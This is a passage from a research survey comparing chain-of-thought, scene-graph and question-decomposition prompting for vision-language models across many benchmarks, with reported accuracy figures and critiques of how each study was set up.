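*DDCoT* (Duty-Distinct Chain-of-Thought; Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is slightly older and relies on language models that could not accept images. It uses GPT-3 and ChatGPT for reasoning and BLIP-2, a smaller model that accepts images, to interpret the images.

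A simpler way to combine the two is to give the language model a caption of the image, but this encourages it to invent what the caption leaves out. For one school science question, the caption was just "a food web", and the language model made up the animals and plants in it. When people rated the truthfulness of the written reasoning, the score fell from 0.883 with no visual information to 0.602 with visual information mixed into the prompt. DDCoT brought it back to 0.855 by separating what the model must see from what it can reason out:

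1. The language model splits the question into basic sub-questions.
2. It answers them on the assumption that it knows nothing about the picture, and writes "Uncertain" wherever it would need to see it.
3. BLIP-2 answers the uncertain sub-questions from the image.
4. The language model receives all the sub-answers, with a warning that some may be wrong, and writes an explanation step by step.
5. It receives the question again with this explanation and gives its final answer.

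In the chart example, BLIP-2 would read the heights of the bars, and the language model would do the addition and subtraction. The warning in step 4 lets the language model reject a visual answer that conflicts with its own knowledge, and Zheng and colleagues show a case in which it did. But the warning would not help with the misread bar, since nothing in the language model's knowledge makes 25 more plausible than 35.

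Zheng and colleagues tested DDCoT on ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 multiple-choice school science questions. On the questions with images, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 70.0% for GPT-3 and from 67.9% to 72.5% for ChatGPT. The lower figures come from earlier papers that used few-shot chain-of-thought, so the comparison changes several things at once. DDCoT removes the worked examples, rewrites the prompt and lets the language model get answers about specific details of the image. Some of the gain may come from the extra visual information.

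DDCoT tests its parts separately, but on a model with 223 million parameters trained on the explanations. On image questions, this model scored 75.1% with explanations from a plain step-by-step prompt and 75.6% when the prompt also split the question. The score rose to 78.2% when the prompt also separated seeing from reasoning, and to 83.3% when it also told the language model to mark what was uncertain. Splitting the question, the feature DDCoT shares with least-to-most prompting, added almost nothing here. It is unclear whether the same holds for ChatGPT with prompting alone.

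### How the prompts did in later tests

Both papers show that a prompt can raise the scores of certain models on certain benchmarks. This is somewhat useful for elicitation, because it shows that GPT-4V can solve at least 43.3% of the Winoground items. It is harder to conclude that the model needed the scene graph in particular. That would require designing the competing prompt with equal care and finding the gain on other benchmarks too.

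Mitra and colleagues tuned their own prompt, Compositional Chain-of-Thought, more carefully than their main baseline, which they describe as the model without any prompt engineering. They compared several versions of their prompt on part of SEED-Bench, one of the benchmarks on which they report gains. There, the scene graph raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 69.9% to 72.1%. They report that dropping the JSON format lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, which would have removed almost all of the gain. Asking for the positions of objects lowered it by 1.6 points, and writing a caption instead of a graph lowered it by 1.4. They also improved the zero-shot chain-of-thought baseline by replacing its extraction phrase with one that gave higher accuracy on most benchmarks. They report no similar effort for direct answering, whether by hand or by automatic search for prompts.

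*COCO-Tree* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2025) reran Compositional Chain-of-Thought on Winoground with a different scoring rule, which uses the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether a caption fits an image, rather than comparing the text the model writes. This change raised the baseline group score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, without a scene graph, from 17.5% to 29.3%. Under the new rule, adding the scene graph lowered that model's score to 26.5% and raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's only from 31.5% to 32.5%, whereas Mitra and colleagues had found a rise from 17.3% to 22.3% for the 13B model. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from getting a usable answer out of the model, which changing the scoring rule does more effectively.

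The prompts have also transferred poorly to other benchmarks. When Mitra and colleagues applied DDCoT to LLaVA-1.5-13B on SEED-Bench, it scored 58.0%, ten points below the same model with no added prompt. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested Mitra and colleagues' own method, Compositional Chain-of-Thought, on VAGUE, where the model sees an image with an ambiguous remark and has to choose what the speaker means. The method scored below direct answering for all 12 models, by 3.7 to 13.1 points. Recent models lost as much as older ones, with GPT-5.2 falling from 59.2% to 47.3% and Gemini 3 Flash from 73.1% to 60.0%. On MoMentS, a set of questions about social scenes in video, the method made little difference to most models.

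Park and colleagues think that a scene graph lists what is in the picture without helping the model interpret it. Their prompt has three stages: describe only what is visible, work out the situation, then judge which answer fits social conventions. It beat direct answering for 11 of the 12 models on VAGUE, and raised GPT-4o from 61.6% to 67.4%. On MoMentS it helped seven models and hurt five. They wrote a separate version for each benchmark, and the VAGUE version includes an instruction to consider whether the remark is "literal, sarcastic, or indirect", which amounts to describing what VAGUE tests. The original least-to-most prompts similarly contained knowledge about their benchmarks.

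In each of these papers, the new prompt scores well and the older one, used as a baseline, scores badly. This may be because prompts are improving, or because scene graphs suit Winoground better than sarcasm detection, but it could also be because each group worked hardest on its own prompt. The later papers promote rival methods, so their low scores for older prompts deserve as much caution as the high scores in the original papers.

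Newer models also seem to benefit less from such prompts. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models released between 2023 and 2025 on questions about the beliefs, intentions and emotions of people in images from many cultures. Zero-shot and Compositional Chain-of-Thought both helped the earlier models significantly but brought minimal gains for the newer ones, so the results from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to what a scene graph would add today. Some researchers have used scene graphs in training instead. *SceneAlign* (2026) uses them to generate examples of good and bad reasoning for a model to learn from.

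### Multimodal-CoT and CoT4Det train the model

Multimodal-CoT, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a method for training a language model with fewer than a billion parameters, not a prompt. In the first stage, the model learns to write an explanation from the question and the image, using explanations that people wrote for ScienceQA. In the second, it learns to give the answer from the question, the image and the explanation. The trained model scored 90.45% on ScienceQA.

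This high score comes from a model trained on thousands of questions from the same benchmark, with explanations to imitate. It is therefore not a case of elicitation, and it doesn't show what a model without that training can do with a better prompt. Papers still often cite it as evidence that step-by-step prompting works on images. The summary table in Zhu and colleagues' survey appears to list no training for Multimodal-CoT, just as it lists none for DDCoT and Compositional Chain-of-Thought.

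The training also transfers badly, even within ScienceQA. Zheng and colleagues trained Multimodal-CoT on two of the benchmark's three subject areas and tested it on the third. On natural science, it scored 51.0% without training on that subject and about 79% with it. On language questions, the corresponding scores were 55.8% and at least 76.8%.

*Cross Domain Evaluation of Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of different datasets* (Tiwari, Maheshwari and Agarwal, 2025) tests the framework on three other benchmarks. It scored 14.3% on ChartQA, 32.0% on A-OKVQA and 21.3% on OK-VQA. The last two pair photographs with questions that require outside knowledge to answer. The A-OKVQA questions have four options, so 32% is only seven points better than guessing.

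These scores are weak evidence about the method, though. Tiwari and colleagues trained the ChartQA model for a single pass through the data on an ordinary processor, using questions a script generated from the charts' tables. The paper also gives the OK-VQA result as 25.2% in one place. Most importantly, Tiwari and colleagues did not train a version without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the written steps helped or hurt. It does show that the ScienceQA result is hard to reproduce elsewhere with modest resources.

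*CoT4Det* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same question about training for object detection, a perception task in which the model has to find every object of certain kinds and give a rectangle for each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is poor at this. It repeats rectangles, outputs them for objects that are not there, and misses small objects in crowded scenes. *CoT4Det* splits the task into three written steps. The model names the kinds of object present, counts each kind, and then gives the coordinates. For a park scene, it might first write that there are two people, one bench and 16 birds. Naming the kinds first should stop it from locating absent objects, and the count gives it a number of rectangles to aim for.

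The model needs training as well as a prompt to produce these steps. Qi and colleagues trained its language model on detection data and general visual questions, and left the visual encoder unchanged. They report results as mean average precision, a detection score that rises when the model finds more of the objects and places the rectangles more accurately.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original image size | Larger images |
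|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| Trained without the steps | 25.5 | 27.0 |
| Trained with the steps | 29.6 | 32.7 |

This comparison separates the effect of training from that of the three steps, both of which contribute to the headline rise from 19.0 to 33.0. At the original image size, training alone added 6.4 points and the steps added another 4.1. With larger images, the steps added 5.7. Written steps can therefore help with a perception task, at least in a model that has learned to produce them, and they help more when the encoder receives more detail. The training slightly lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks, from 83.5% to 81.9% on the English version of MMBench.

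Qi and colleagues did not prompt the original, untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the three steps, so we can't tell whether it could already have used them. This test would have been simple to add as a fourth row in the table.

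## Comparisons of step-by-step and direct answers across image tasks

Researchers who tested scene graphs and similar prompts were mostly testing prompts they had invented. Others have measured the effect of simply asking a model to reason, by running the same models on the same questions with and without that request. They usually find that it improves performance in mathematics and science but worsens it in counting and locating objects. But results for individual models vary widely, and some of the largest effects come from how the researchers set up the test.

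### Twelve tasks and 14 models

Jin and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their step-by-step prompt, p₁, tells the model to think first "as an internal monologue" and then give its final answer. Their direct prompt, p₂, tells it to generate the answer at once. With I for the image, q for the question, r for the reasoning and a for the answer, the two conditions are

r, a = M(I, p₁, q)

a = M(I, p₂, q)

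This procedure needs only one call, unlike the original zero-shot chain-of-thought procedure. The model puts its reasoning in tags and usually puts its answer in a box so that a scoring program can find it. For some tasks, the first prompt also includes "Let's think step by step".

Jin and colleagues tested both prompts on 14 models that had no special training in long reasoning. Ten were open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Gemma and Mistral families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The other four were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 12 tasks had 3,400 questions in total, 2,200 on perception and 1,200 on reasoning.

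Reasoning before answering raised average accuracy by 6.1 points on mathematics, 4.9 on questions about several images and 2.9 on science. It lowered average accuracy by 4.8 points on counting, 4.6 on locating objects and 3.3 on questions that need outside knowledge.

Jin and colleagues suggest that perception questions don't need the extra steps, which may only distract the model. In one counting question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven of the nine items in the picture, one by one, and answered 7. A written list is more useful with several images, because the model can describe each image and then compare the descriptions. The loss on knowledge questions resembles the one Kojima and colleagues found on CommonsenseQA in 2022.

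On logical and algorithmic puzzles, larger models often did better when they reasoned in writing, while smaller ones tended to do worse. One puzzle shows a three-by-three grid with fresh and rotten kiwis. The rot spreads to neighbouring fruit every minute, and the question is how long it takes until no fresh kiwi is left. To answer, the model has to read the grid correctly and then keep track of every change.

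These averages are not accurate to a tenth of a point. Eight of the 12 tasks had only 200 questions each, so the 2.9-point gain in science amounts to about six questions per model. Jin and colleagues took one reply per question at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes replies vary from run to run. Averaging over 14 models removes much of that variation, but all 14 answered the same questions, so it does not remove any effect of which questions were chosen.

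In the object-location task, both prompts also tell the model to put an option letter in a box, although there are no options, and then to give coordinates in another format. In the pink-shirt example, the reference rectangle ends 426 units down the image, but InternVL3-38B, after reasoning, put the lower edge at 987. It may have been measuring in thousandths of the image's height. Part of the 4.6-point loss could therefore come from the answer format.

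Jin and colleagues also tested eight reasoning models and compared six of them with ordinary models from the same families. The five open reasoning models did only slightly better overall than their counterparts, perhaps because their developers had trained them mostly on mathematics. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. This difference reflects training as well as written reasoning, so it does not measure the effect of prompting. But it suggests that reasoning can help a great deal on visual puzzles once a model has learned to reason well.

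### Probes for seeing and calculating

To find out what limits the gains, Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write small questions, called probes, about steps within the mathematics and logic problems. A visual probe requires the image, while a textual probe covers the steps that remain once the model has the visual information. For the problem with four angles along a straight line, a visual probe might ask which fractions of x mark the angles, and a textual probe might ask for x, given that x/6 + x/4 + x/3 + x/2 = 180.

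Models scored an average of 20 points higher on textual probes than on visual ones. Models that did well on visual probes also tended to do well on the full problems, and this correlation was stronger than the one for textual probes. Jin and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning is the main bottleneck.

Jin and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes by hand into perception errors and reasoning errors, in which the model saw the content correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reasoning errors made up more than 80% of the failures on logic problems. In the terms used earlier for text, a model can fail to find a plan or to carry it out, even when every element of the picture is correctly described.

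The 20-point gap is harder to interpret, because nothing ensures that the two kinds of probe are equally difficult apart from the image. Solving a given equation, for example, may be an easy step. GPT-4.1 screened the probes, and a manual check of 400 found 93.0% of the mathematics probes and 88.5% of the logic probes to be sound. However, the screening instructions printed in the appendix require textual probes to depend on the image, when they should not. This may be a copying error. If GPT-4.1 received those instructions, some textual probes probably had a visual element, and the true gap may be larger.

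Jin and colleagues then looked at how often models go back to the image. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark visual reflection, where the model rechecks what is in the image ("Let me double-check the image"), and verbal reflection, where it rechecks its argument. Verbal reflection rose until about the middle of the reasoning and then fell, while visual reflection declined from start to finish. The models' attention weights, which measure how much each new token draws on earlier ones, also shifted from the visual tokens to the written reasoning.

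Both trends have partly mundane explanations. The marking instructions count describing something in the image as visual reflection, and it is natural to describe a picture before drawing conclusions from it. Attention weights sum to one, so text takes a larger share as it grows, even if the model weights every token equally.

A third test gives better evidence that the models examine images only superficially. Jin and colleagues covered crucial parts of the images with mosaics, so the right response was to decline to answer. The reasoning models expressed more doubt about the image and their arguments, but they rarely declined. OpenAI's o3, which can crop and enlarge images, did better in the one example shown. It zoomed in on the covered area, found too little detail and refused to answer.

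### Perception and reasoning on other benchmarks

The ChartQA losses mentioned earlier fit this pattern. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which reports those losses, also compares step-by-step and direct answers on CLEVR and CV-Bench. CLEVR has questions about counts and positions in computer-generated scenes, and CV-Bench tests fine-grained visual understanding.

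| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step by step (%) | InternVL3.5-4B, direct (%) | InternVL3.5-4B, step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 83.4 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 82.3 |
| CLEVR | 86.3 | 85.7 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| CV-Bench | 70.8 | 67.0 | 61.8 | 59.8 |

Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, but the changes on CLEVR are too small to mean much. The paper attributes the losses partly to models settling on an answer before reasoning through the problem.

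*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built to test whether chain-of-thought helps reasoning without harming perception, with 837 reasoning questions and 293 perception questions. One prompt asks for a step-by-step answer with all intermediate reasoning, and the other asks for "the final answer without any other output". GPT-4o mini extracts the answers, so a model is less likely to lose points for an unusual format than it would be with a simple scoring program.

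Five of the 14 models often reasoned step by step even when prompted to answer directly, so they have no proper baseline. The other nine scored as follows.

| Model | Perception, direct (%) | Perception, step by step (%) | Reasoning, direct (%) | Reasoning, step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49.8 | 46.1 | 19.4 | 16.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 60.8 | 61.1 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
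| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 64.2 | 59.4 | 28.3 | 26.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 64.2 | 57.3 | 29.4 | 30.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 62.1 | 62.5 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 70.3 | 68.3 | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.1 | 60.1 | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 75.4 | 68.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 71.0 | 35.5 | 40.6 |

On reasoning questions, answering step by step instead of directly lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 4.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter version but raised it by 2.4 points in the 72-billion-parameter version. On perception questions, it lowered the smaller model's score by 3.1 points and the larger model's by 6.5.

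Jiang and colleagues also averaged the changes on perception and reasoning questions within each of three subjects. On questions about space and time, GPT-4o gained 5.5 points, while the other eight models lost points, including 14.4 for MiniCPM-V-2.6 and 11.8 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Changes were smaller on text reading, ranging from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 2.5, and on general scenes, ranging from a loss of 6.4 to a gain of 3.2.

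This result is partly circular because of how Jiang and colleagues sorted the questions. They first ran GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B with both prompts, and took a better score with chain-of-thought as a sign that a group of questions was about reasoning. Experts then reviewed each question individually, but the reasoning set will still have tended to include questions on which GPT-4o benefits from reasoning, and GPT-4o shows the largest gain of all on that set. The sorting favored Qwen2-VL-7B in the same way, yet that model still lost 4.8 points.

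### Examination questions, charts and social questions

The largest credible gains from step-by-step answers are on examination questions. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) made the college-level questions of MMMU harder by removing those that language models could answer without the image and raising the number of options from four to as many as ten. The resulting set has 1,730 questions, each in a standard version and a version where the whole question appears in a screenshot or photograph.

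On the standard version, chain-of-thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 42.7% with direct answering to 55.0%. LLaVA-OneVision-72B improved very little, and VILA-1.5-40B's score fell considerably. Yue and colleagues think the drop may have occurred because the model had trouble following instructions and keeping to the answer format.

The gains from step-by-step answers also depended on the subject. GPT-4o improved by 14.5 points in technology and engineering and by 8.2 in science, but by only 1.6 in art and design. LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained 2.3 points in technology and engineering and lost 17.1 in art and design. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to how much structured reasoning each field requires, since questions about art call more for interpretation.

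Another prompt had the model write out the text in the screenshot before solving the problem. This made almost no difference to most models. GPT-4o scored 49.7% with the prompt and 49.4% without it, and it could already transcribe the text with 92.3% accuracy. Putting visual input into words seems to add little when the model already reads it well.

Yue and colleagues' main results use the higher of each model's scores from the two prompts. You therefore can't tell from a model's overall MMMU-Pro score alone whether it was prompted to answer step by step or directly.

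Results on charts are mixed. In *MultiChartQA* (2024), where each problem involves several charts, the normal prompt encourages the model to write out its calculations. Most models did much worse when a second prompt forbade this, especially the closed ones, although half of the open models did as well or better. The paper suggests that the open models, at around 7 billion parameters, may have been too small to benefit from writing out their calculations. The models that lost accuracy on ChartQA were about the same size, so the two findings are compatible. Questions about several charts also probably need more steps.

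M3CoT seems well suited to testing step-by-step prompts. Its 11,459 problems cover science, mathematics and common sense, according to *AIM-CoT* (2025), and *MIRL* (2026) describes it as a response to earlier benchmarks that required only one step of visual reasoning or none. Its reference explanations are long, averaging 293 tokens, according to *Interleaved-Modal Chain-of-Thought* (2024).

Park and colleagues found little benefit from chain-of-thought on the parts of M3CoT about social science and social common sense. It raised GPT-4o's score from 57.2% to 59.1% and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 65.1% to 62.8%. Among reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 81.8% to 81.2%, while OpenAI's o1 fell from 81.4% to 66.2%. It is unclear why o1 lost so much. Park and colleagues' own three-stage prompt also asks for written steps but left o1's score almost unchanged, so asking for steps can't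 alone explain the loss.

### Video and theory of mind

Asking models to reason has had very little effect on video tasks. *MMR-V* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 1,257 questions about 317 videos. It shares several authors with the comparison of 12 tasks. Some questions depend on visible details, such as two lighters hidden in a magician's hand, and others on implied meaning, such as whether a girl's room number, 7, stands for good luck. The evidence is often far from the moment the question mentions, and each question has about ten options.

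Zhu and colleagues report an average gain of 0.88 points from chain-of-thought, but the individual scores in their results table give an average of about 0.3 points. The 15 models without special training in reasoning gained about 0.7 points on average, and ten of them improved. GPT-4.1 (from 46.6% to 48.9%) and GPT-4o (from 52.8% to 55.0%) were among those that improved most. The six reasoning models lost an average of 0.7 points, with five getting slightly worse. Most of these changes could be due to chance, since a score on 1,257 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points.

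GPT-4o's gain may come from the way Zhu and colleagues wrote the wrong options. To make them convincing, they had GPT-4o answer the questions directly and kept its mistakes. The options therefore include answers that GPT-4o tends to give when it doesn't reason first.

For Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding video frames helped more than chain-of-thought prompting. Chain-of-thought added 1.7 points with 16 frames per video, while raising the number of frames to 512 added 5.4 points with no change of prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the written reasoning was about the question and the options, and only about 10% analysed the video. The highest-scoring models devoted more of their reasoning to frames other than the one in the question.

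Al Nazi and colleagues report the widest range of results in their study of theory of mind. They tested ten models on 5,095 multiple-choice questions about people's thoughts and feelings.

| Model | Released | Direct answering (%) | Zero-shot chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna | May 2023 | 25.7 | 64.8 |
| IDEFICS-9B | August 2023 | 21.0 | 46.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | August 2023 | 57.5 | 42.1 |
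| LLaVA-1.5-7B | September 2023 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | January 2024 | 71.3 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | September 2024 | 15.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 93.9 | 39.2 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | March 2025 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | August 2025 | 88.2 | 31.9 |

The collapse of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5 was an artefact of the 256-token limit that Al Nazi and colleagues had set on replies. The two models often reached the limit before giving an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL scored 90.7% and InternVL-3.5 scored 92.0%. Losses of more than 50 points became a loss of 3.2 points for one model and a gain of 3.8 for the other. Al Nazi and colleagues did not repeat the test for Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-Next, so the 256-token limit may explain some of those models' losses too.

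The large gains also warrant caution. With direct answering, IDEFICS and Llama scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and InstructBLIP scored barely above it. Al Nazi and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that such models need explicit reasoning. But a score well below chance usually means that a model isn't giving usable answers, and a longer prompt with a clear answer format could fix this without improving its reasoning.

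The benchmark hardly tests vision in the newer models. On one part, Qwen2.5-VL scored 94.6% without the image and 95.7% with it. Al Nazi and colleagues attribute this small difference to the answer options, because the correct description of a person tends to be the most positive one. A model that can find the answer this way has little to gain from reasoning about the image.

### Direction and size of the effects

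The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from direct answering to step-by-step prompting. Figures that combine several models are simple averages.

| Type of task | Change | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | −4.8 | 14 models, 2024–25 | Jin and colleagues |
| Locating objects | −4.6 | 14 models, 2024–25 | Jin and colleagues |
| Outside knowledge | −3.3 | 14 models, 2024–25 | Jin and colleagues |
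| Mixed perception | −3.0 | Nine models, 2024 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Single charts | −4.2 and −3.9 | Two small models, 2025 | *Attention-guided Fine-tuning* |
| Fine-grained vision (CV-Bench) | −3.8 and −2.0 | Two small models, 2025 | *Attention-guided Fine-tuning* |
| Visual mathematics | +6.1 | 14 models, 2024–25 | Jin and colleagues |
| Several images | +4.9 | 14 models, 2024–25 | Jin and colleagues |
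| College examinations, four options | +2.9 | 14 models, 2024–25 | Jin and colleagues |
| College examinations, up to ten options | +12.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Yue and colleagues |
| Mixed reasoning | +0.1 | Nine models, 2024 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Social questions | +1.9 and −2.3 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Park and colleagues |
| Social questions | −15.2 and −0.6 | o1 and Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning models | Park and colleagues |
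| Video | +0.7 | 15 models, 2024–25 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Video | −0.7 | Six reasoning models, 2025 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Theory of mind | −3.2 to +3.8 | Four small models, 2024–25, two of them with a longer token limit | Al Nazi and colleagues |

An average over models may not show how any one of them performs. The average gain of 0.1 points on mixed reasoning includes a 5.1-point gain for GPT-4o and a 4.8-point loss for Qwen2-VL-7B. Averages also depend on which models the researchers include. Jin and colleagues count each size of a model separately, so Qwen and InternVL models make up half of their 14. The average for college examinations also combines subjects such as engineering and art, where Yue and colleagues found very different gains.

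Results differ most for small models on reasoning tasks. Jin and colleagues report gains in mathematics for almost all of their models, but three of the five smallest models in MME-CoT did worse on reasoning questions when they wrote out steps. MME-CoT mixes mathematics with other subjects, including logic, where Jin and colleagues also saw small models struggle. Most of its models are also a generation older. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

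Results on counting also differ. Jin and colleagues found a 4.8-point loss on Super-CLEVR, while the losses on the original CLEVR were about half a point or less. But CLEVR also includes comparisons and logical questions, where written steps may make up for errors in counting.

Among reasoning models, only o1 had a large loss, of 15.2 points on social questions. None of the six reasoning models in the video study lost more than 1.5 points. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest reasoning models in these comparisons, both changed by less than one point. They probably do reasoning that the user doesn't see even when asked for a direct answer, so the added instruction has little effect.

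## Tests of least-to-most and other question decomposition on images

Zero-shot chain-of-thought lets the model choose its own steps. Question decomposition adds structure by splitting the question into sub-questions. Researchers have seldom tested the original form of least-to-most prompting, one such method, on images. They have more often tested simpler ways of splitting questions, which improved results on some benchmarks and worsened them on others.

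### A least-to-most prompt for Olympiad problems

The most direct test is *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, April 2026), a collection of over 1,300 Olympiad problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Each problem has about three images on average, which the solver has to combine. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the models tested, with 50.5%. On a sample of 52 problems it scored 48%, while two experts scored over 80% and two undergraduates from other fields scored 58% and 62%.

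The standard prompt opens with "Please reason step by step", presents the question with its images, and ends with "Let's think step-by-step!" The least-to-most prompt replaces the last sentence with "Let's break down this problem and solve it one by one." A plan-and-solve prompt asks the model to devise a plan and then carry it out, and another prompt tells it to visualise the state after each step. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the prompts.

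This is a weak test of least-to-most prompting, because one sentence replaces the worked examples and separate calls that Zhou and colleagues used. The model gets no example of how to split an Olympiad problem, and it answers in a single reply, which may not include a list of subproblems.

Every prompt in the comparison also begins by asking for step-by-step reasoning, so the result shows only what a sentence about splitting the question adds to chain-of-thought. That gain may be small even when splitting works. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, least-to-most prompting originally beat chain-of-thought by only 1.5 points. With 1,300 questions, a score has a standard error of a little over one point, so a gain of that size could easily go unnoticed.

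The least-to-most prompt tested on these problems had no solved examples, and another experiment suggests that such examples help. When Chen and colleagues added solved Olympiad problems to the prompt, scores improved substantially, most of all when the examples' images were removed. But these examples showed complete solutions without explicitly splitting the problems into parts, so the experiment doesn't show that a full least-to-most prompt would have done better.

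Chen and colleagues also tried to turn off reasoning with a prompt that asks for only the final answer. This made little difference to either reasoning models or ordinary ones. The result is surprising because written steps raised several models' scores on college-level exam questions. Reasoning models may have kept reasoning without showing it, but that can't explain the result for ordinary models.

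Training had a much larger effect. Alibaba publishes Qwen3-VL in an "instruct" version and a "thinking" version trained to reason at length. The thinking version scored about 10 points higher overall. In mathematics, it led by 20 to 27 points for models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model, with 2 billion, gained nothing overall (9.4% for thinking, 9.7% for instruct). A second model graded the answers, accepting one only if the conclusion was right and the reasoning supported it.

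When Chen and colleagues joined all the images for a problem into one picture, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 24.1% to 33.7%. They attribute about 30% of the models' errors to failures to connect information across images. A general instruction to break the problem down doesn't specify which images belong together.

An earlier experiment was closer to the original method because its prompts contained worked examples. In *SADL*, Dang, Le and colleagues (2024) gave two worked examples to OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model that can learn from examples in its prompt. They tested it on GQA, CLEVR and CRIC, three benchmarks whose questions combine several conditions. Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting each beat examples without steps by less than three points, and least-to-most prompting was no better than chain-of-thought.

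Dang and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is connecting words to the picture, since a model's visual tokens don't divide neatly into separate concepts. In their modified method, a language model, Vicuna-13B, splits the question without seeing the image. For "Are there men to the left of the person holding the umbrella?", it generates five questions: whether there is an umbrella, whether there is a person, whether that person is holding the umbrella, whether there are men, and whether the men are to the person's left. OpenFlamingo then answers these one at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt.

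This is very close to least-to-most prompting, which also ends with a sub-question that repeats the original one. Dang and colleagues report that their method did better than both older methods. However, it also searches the benchmark's training set for examples that resemble the question and image, and some of its advantage probably comes from those examples.

### Splitting every question or only the uncertain ones

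Khan, BG and colleagues (2023) ran the first large study of question decomposition with vision-language models, *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*. They used BLIP-2, the model that DDCoT relied on to interpret images. They began with sub-questions written by people to find out whether the model could use good ones at all.

The questions came from VQA-Introspect, which pairs 22,000 reasoning questions with simpler questions about what is visible. For example, "Can I eat this banana?" is paired with a question about the banana's colour. Khan and colleagues placed one simpler question and its answer before the main question. The results below are for the larger of two BLIP-2 models, which has 13 billion parameters.

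| Text placed before the main question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1 |
| Human sub-question with human answer | 89.8 |
| Human sub-question with the model's own answer | 83.9 |
| Human sub-question without an answer | 84.1 |
| Human sub-question and answer, words scrambled | 86.0 |

Scrambling the words lowered the score but left almost two-thirds of the gain. Khan and colleagues conclude from the lower score that the model was using the meaning of the text, but this is true of only part of the gain. The scrambled text also did better than an intact sub-question that the model had to answer itself. Much of the benefit therefore came from information in the human answers, which a model that splits its own questions doesn't have. BLIP-2 did no better when it answered the sub-question than when nobody did.

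Khan and colleagues then had models write the sub-questions, after showing them three examples of how to do so. BLIP-2 answered each sub-question from the image and tried the main question again. To measure the effect, they calculated what share of the wrong answers this corrected and what share of the right answers it spoiled. If e is the share of questions that the model gets wrong without splitting, c the share of those that splitting corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

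change in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × s

On A-OKVQA, BLIP-2 initially got 46.99% of the questions wrong. When every question was split into sub-questions that the model wrote itself, it corrected 14.13% of its wrong answers but changed 26.36% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy therefore fell by 7.33 points (0.4699 × 14.13 − 0.5301 × 26.36 = −7.33).

To limit the damage, Khan and colleagues proposed splitting only the questions on which the model is unsure. The procedure has three steps:

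1. The model answers directly, and the program records the probability that the model assigned to its answer.
2. If this probability is above a chosen threshold, the answer stands.
3. If not, the model writes a sub-question, answers it from the image, and answers the main question again with both in view.

As the threshold rises, the model goes from reconsidering only its least confident answers to reconsidering almost all of them. The next table shows the results when the larger BLIP-2 wrote and answered its own sub-questions. The figures for splitting every question follow from the formula above. ArtVQA's questions are about works of art, and SLAKE's are about medical images.

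| Benchmark | Accuracy without splitting (%) | Change if every question is split | Change at the best threshold | Share of questions split at that threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 53.4 | −7.3 | +1.9 | 25 |
| OK-VQA | 39.8 | −1.8 | +1.7 | 24 |
| ArtVQA | 16.9 | +5.3 | +6.0 | 86 |
| SLAKE | 22.6 | +9.1 | +10.4 | 42 |

Splitting questions helps most where the model's initial accuracy is lowest, partly because a model that gets 80% of its answers wrong has few right answers that splitting could turn into wrong ones. On ordinary photographs, where the model started with more right answers, it gained less than two points even with the best threshold.

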